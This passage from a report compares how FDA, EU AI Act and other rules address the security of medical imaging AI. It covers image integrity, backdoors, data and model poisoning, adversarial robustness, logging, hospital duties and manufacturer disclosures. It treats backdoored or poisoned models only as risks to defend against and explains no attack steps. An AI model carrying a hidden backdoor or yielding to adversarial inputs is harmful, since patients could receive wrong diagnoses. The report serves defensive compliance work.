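| 2. Image unaltered? | Recommended: verify incoming data | General security duty | General safety duty |
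| 3. Faithful, suitable input? | Required: software validation. Recommended: format and range checks | Required: software validation | Required: software validation |
| 4. Approved model, no backdoor? | Required: bill of materials. Recommended: authenticate code before running it | From 2028: measures against data and model poisoning, where appropriate | General safety duty |
| 5. Did that model run on that image? | Recommended: security logs and protection of running code | From 2028: event logs | No specific rule |
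| 6. Stable under small changes? | Adversarial examples only in draft guidance | From 2028: robustness and, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples | No specific rule |
| 7. Result unchanged? | Recommended: make outputs verifiable | General security duty | General safety duty |

None of the three regimes requires a server to attest which model produced a result, or specifically requires a scanner to sign its images. The FDA mentions trusted execution environments, but as a way to limit the damage from a break-in. No regime sets a minimum accuracy under adversarial attack, so a manufacturer that could justify its measures as appropriate could comply with Article 15 and still sell a model that a strong attack defeats.

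A manufacturer might still choose signatures or attestation to meet a general duty. Regulators would then assess the evidence it submitted, but they couldn't fault a competitor merely for using a different method.

### What the hospital is responsible for

The FDA calls cybersecurity a responsibility that manufacturers share with hospitals and others. Its device rules bind the manufacturer, who must secure the product and consider the systems it connects to. The hospital decides which scanners to buy, who can log in to the PACS and whether to turn on TLS.

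A manufacturer can pass some risks on to the hospital, for example by telling it to put the AI server behind a firewall. The FDA accepts this only if the manufacturer understands the risk and explains it to users who are able to manage it. Telling a hospital to "use a secure network" would be a poor way to deal with a PACS that can't encrypt its traffic.

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health data law, requires hospitals to protect electronic patient data from improper alteration. The rule also lists an electronic mechanism to confirm that nobody has altered the data without authorisation, which is the closest US law comes to requiring signed scans. But a hospital may use an alternative if it documents why such a mechanism would not be reasonable. EU data protection law also requires appropriate security for patient data without prescribing signatures.

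From August 2028, EU hospitals that use high-risk medical AI will have to follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system and make sure any input data they control suits the system's purpose. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short to trace every patient affected by a backdoor.

Under the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the manufacturer's duties. A hospital that wants to adjust the threshold for flagging nodules in its own patients should therefore first ask the manufacturer whether the approved settings allow the change.

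### What manufacturers disclose

The FDA normally publishes a summary of each device it clears through the 510(k) route. US regulations require the summary to describe the device, compare it with an earlier device and briefly discuss the tests that support the comparison. The regulations don't specifically require results from adversarial, backdoor or penetration tests. If a summary doesn't mention adversarial testing, the manufacturer may have done none or may have left it out.

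The FDA suggests that the documents that come with the product include the bill of materials, a list of network ports, instructions for secure settings, a description of the logs and the date when security support ends. Manufacturers can put much of this in a standard industry form, the Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security. The penetration test report goes to the FDA but isn't among the suggested documents for users, so a hospital that wants to read it should ask for it before signing the contract.

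The AI Act will help EU hospitals by requiring the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer has tested. A robustness figure is of little use unless the manufacturer also states the type of attack tested and the largest change the attack was allowed to make to the image.
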